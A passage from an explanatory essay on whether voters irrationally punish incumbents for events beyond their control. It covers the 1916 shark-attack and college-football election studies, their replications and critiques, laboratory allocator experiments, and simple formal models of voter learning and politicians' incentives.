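Achen and Bartels reply that the national figure is irrelevant. They never claimed that shark attacks in general reduce a president's vote, because most attacks do not ruin a local economy or lead people to blame the president. They also defend their choices for New Jersey on historical grounds. Hudson, for example, one of the extra coastal counties, had docks and warehouses rather than beach resorts. They still find an effect of about three points when they account for immigrants and party machines in several other ways.

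There is so little data that including one town, Seaside Park, where only 90 people voted in 1916, cuts the estimate for Ocean County by more than half. Achen and Bartels left the town out because they believed its 1912 total included voters from neighbouring Seaside Heights, which became a separate borough in 1913. Fowler and Hall point out that Seaside Heights had legally belonged to a different township, on the mainland.

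Achen and Bartels found in the archives that voting in that township would have meant a rail journey of more than 11 miles with two connections. Seaside Heights children went to school in Seaside Park, and the Democratic share in Seaside Park jumped by 10 points as soon as the heavily Republican Seaside Heights began voting separately. Achen and Bartels are probably right about this town. But Fowler and Hall found no effect when they pooled 67 beach and near-beach towns from all four counties. Achen and Bartels say that the other three counties are harder to divide into beach and inland towns, and that Fowler and Hall give too little detail about how they divided them.

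In their most damaging test, Fowler and Hall compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state results from presidential elections, leaving out any state with a recent fatal shark attack. In 32% of these results, the coastal and inland swings differed by at least as much as in New Jersey in 1916. The difference was statistically significant in 27%, but would have been in only about 5% if the usual calculations were reliable. Neighbouring counties tend to move together for many reasons, so the original statistics greatly overstate how much independent evidence New Jersey's four shore counties provide.

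Achen and Bartels answer that this shows only that many things influence elections, and that their critics have not named anything else that could have shifted the Jersey Shore vote that year. But researchers can doubt that sharks caused a swing without knowing what did. In a blog post, *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) agrees with Fowler and Hall that the evidence is much weaker than it first looked, though he adds that the book's larger argument doesn't depend on it.

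Achen and Bartels have other evidence, including a study of droughts and wet spells over the whole twentieth century. Voters seemed to punish incumbents for them most of the time. They also report that voters did not punish the government for the Spanish flu, when they reasonably could have. Fowler and Hall object that if punishing and failing to punish both count as irrational, no result could have counted in the voters' favour. Research on the 1916 shark attacks continues, including *Beaches or Boarding* (2026), but even a firm answer would concern only one very unusual summer.

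### What a flood can reveal

Even if voters did turn against Wilson because of the sharks, they may not have been irrational. A president can't prevent shark attacks, but he can respond to them well or badly. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg 2018) argues that events outside a politician's control change what voters can learn about the politician.

Suppose a mayor either maintains the town's flood defences or neglects them, and voters cannot tell which. The voters think there is a 60% chance that the current mayor maintains the defences and a 50% chance that a challenger would. If there is no flood, they learn nothing and re-elect the mayor.

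In a flood, the defences hold 90% of the time if the mayor has maintained them and 30% of the time if not. They therefore hold with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%.

If the flood defenses hold, voters become 82% confident that the mayor is competent and re-elect her. If the defenses fail, their confidence drops to 18% and she loses. A flood therefore lowers her chance of re-election from 100% to 66%, even though voters don't blame her for the rain. A researcher who found that mayors lose votes after floods would be wrong to conclude that voters confuse bad luck with incompetence.

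Floods can also help incumbents. If voters were only 40% confident in the mayor at first, she would lose without a flood. If there were a flood, the defences would hold 54% of the time, and whenever they held, voters would become 67% confident in her and re-elect her.

### College football

Voters can't learn anything about a senator's competence from a football result, so any effect on elections would be much harder to defend as sensible. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, reported that the incumbent gained 1.61 percentage points when the local college team won in the ten days before an election for president, senator or governor. They used betting odds to separate surprising results from expected ones, since places with good teams might differ in other ways that affect the vote.

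In a survey during the 2009 college basketball tournament, surprising wins and losses affected people's approval of the president. The effect was smaller when the researchers made people more aware of the reasons for their mood.

Anthony Fowler, who later co-wrote the critique of the shark study, and Pablo Montagnes suspected that the apparent effect of college football games on elections was a fluke. They could not replay 50 years of games, so they tested predictions that should hold if the effect were real, as *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* explains. The effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is running again. Professional football should have an effect too. None of these predictions held up.

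In *Determining false-positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2015) objected that these tests ignored the betting odds and the basketball survey. They argued that the result could be a fluke only if teams had been lucky in more than one way over many years. In a reply, Fowler and Montagnes (2015) accepted the original research design but still thought the finding was probably due to chance, which can mislead even researchers who do everything right.

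In *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior*, Graham, Huber and colleagues (2023) repeated three well-known studies of whether football, tornadoes, and droughts and floods affect voting, after publishing their analysis plans. Two members of the team, Malhotra and Mo, had worked on the original football study. The team found that each study held up well in some respects and badly in others. Adding newer football data weakened the estimated effect, but most estimates still had the expected sign.

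Fowler and Montagnes think this is what one would expect from a fluke. Suppose an original study of 1,000 cases found an effect of 1.6 points by pure luck, and 400 new cases show no effect at all. The pooled estimate is

(1,000 × 1.6 + 400 × 0) / 1,400 ≈ 1.1 points,

which looks like a weaker version of the original result. They therefore looked at the new elections alone, those from 2007 to 2016, and found that most estimates went the wrong way. They could also rule out an effect as large as the original one.

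*How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies*, the reply by Graham and colleagues, accepts that the original finding was overstated but disputes which data are new. Graham and colleagues count 1980 to 1984 as new because the first study had no betting odds for those years, and by that definition the new data strengthen the case for an effect. Fowler and Montagnes respond on the *Journal of Politics* blog that the original study already included the votes and games from those years, and that the published plan had called them "in-sample". Their argument is stronger, because any luck in the original data would affect the estimates with or without the odds.

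The two sides now agree that 1.61 points was too high but disagree about whether a meaningful effect remains. Gelman (2022), in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes*, doubts that the effect is exactly zero but expects it to be small and variable. He argues that if football, sharks and dozens of other things each had large effects, those effects would constantly interfere with one another and researchers could hardly detect any of them. Fowler agrees that "false positive" is imperfect shorthand for an effect that is probably negligible. Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched almost a century of Irish election results with sports results and found evidence against an effect.

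Football could hardly matter in a national vote even if the original estimate were right. Suppose a country has 50 areas of equal size, each with its own team and an even chance of a win. If a win instead of a loss moves the local vote by 1.6 points, each area ends up 0.8 points above or below its average. Across 50 independent games, the national vote typically moves by only

0.8 / √50 ≈ 0.1 points.

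The vote in a state that follows a single team could still shift by the full 0.8 points, which might decide a close race for governor or senator. But a recession affects the whole country at once, so if voters wrongly blame the government for one, their mistakes do not cancel out in this way.

### Incumbents in the laboratory

Election data can't easily settle whether individual voters make such mistakes, because many other things affect elections. Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, studied these mistakes in simple games. An "allocator", who stood in for an incumbent politician, made a series of payments to each participant, who then decided whether to keep that allocator or take a new one for the rest of the game. Participants earned more if they chose well, and the researchers told them to give all the past payments equal weight.

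The participants made three kinds of mistake, one in each experiment:

- They gave too much weight to recent payments when they learned about the upcoming choice only shortly before making it.
- They let the result of an unrelated lottery, which had changed their own winnings, affect whether they kept the allocator.
- They gave more weight to recent payments when they heard rhetoric that drew attention to them.

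The first mistake could cost a participant money. Suppose an allocator pays 10 tokens in each of 12 rounds and 6 tokens in each of the next four, an average of 9. If a new allocator would pay 8 on average, the participant should keep the old one. A participant who judges by the last four rounds would expect only 6 from the old allocator and switch.

The experiment gives better evidence of irrationality than a drop in Wilson's vote does, because the participants had the information they needed and a reason to use it. The lottery had nothing to do with the allocator, just as a football game has nothing to do with the government. The experiment therefore makes it more plausible that irrelevant good fortune can influence a voter, but it can't show how much, if at all, football changes election results.

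The lottery mistake should mostly cancel out in a large electorate, since some people are having a good week and others a bad one. Giving too much weight to recent events is more serious because many voters may overweight the same events at the same time. A government could exploit this by arranging good news just before an election, even if its policies left people worse off over the whole term.

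### Better voters, worse roads

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) argues that a country would not necessarily be better governed if its voters were better informed and more rational, because politicians adapt to the voters they face.

Imagine two towns that plan to abolish the office of mayor after two more terms, with one election in between. Half of all possible mayors are competent. A mayor can also work hard or take it easy, and either way the roads may turn out well or badly:

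| Mayor | Chance of good roads if she works hard | Chance of good roads if she takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 50% |
| Incompetent | 50% | 10% |

A mayor loses 2 units of comfort by working hard, and re-election is worth 10. No mayor works hard in the second term, because there is no further election to win.

In the first town, voters can see only the roads, so they re-elect the mayor if the roads are good and replace her if they are bad. Hard work raises any mayor's chance of re-election by 40 percentage points. That increase is worth 4 units to her and the effort takes away only 2, so all first-term mayors work hard. The voters' rule is rational because a mayor with good roads is 64% likely to be competent, compared with 17% for a mayor with bad roads.

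Voters in the second town can tell whether their mayor is competent. They re-elect competent mayors and replace incompetent ones, whatever state the roads are in. Hard work doesn't affect a mayor's chances of re-election, so mayors don't work hard.

| | First town: voters see only the roads | Second town: voters also know competence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good roads in the first term | 70% | 30% |
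| Chance of a competent mayor in the second term | 60% | 75% |
| Chance of good roads in the second term | 34% | 40% |

The better-informed voters choose better mayors but get worse roads, with good ones 35% of the time over the two terms instead of 52%.

Irrationality can help in the same way. Suppose the voters in the second town know how competent their mayor is but vote on the roads anyway, because bad roads make them angry. They will sometimes knowingly throw out a competent mayor and keep an incompetent one. But their mayors now have to work hard, so they get roads as good as the first town's.

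Better-informed voters don't always get worse government. The second town would have done better if hard work had made no difference to the roads. In their account of the football dispute, Fowler and Montagnes describe the general result that irrational voting makes voters worse at selecting politicians but may strengthen or weaken politicians' incentives.

This makes it risky to judge an electorate by how well its country is governed. Someone comparing the two towns' roads would think the first town had better-informed voters, and could not tell the rational voters in the first town from the angry voters in the second.
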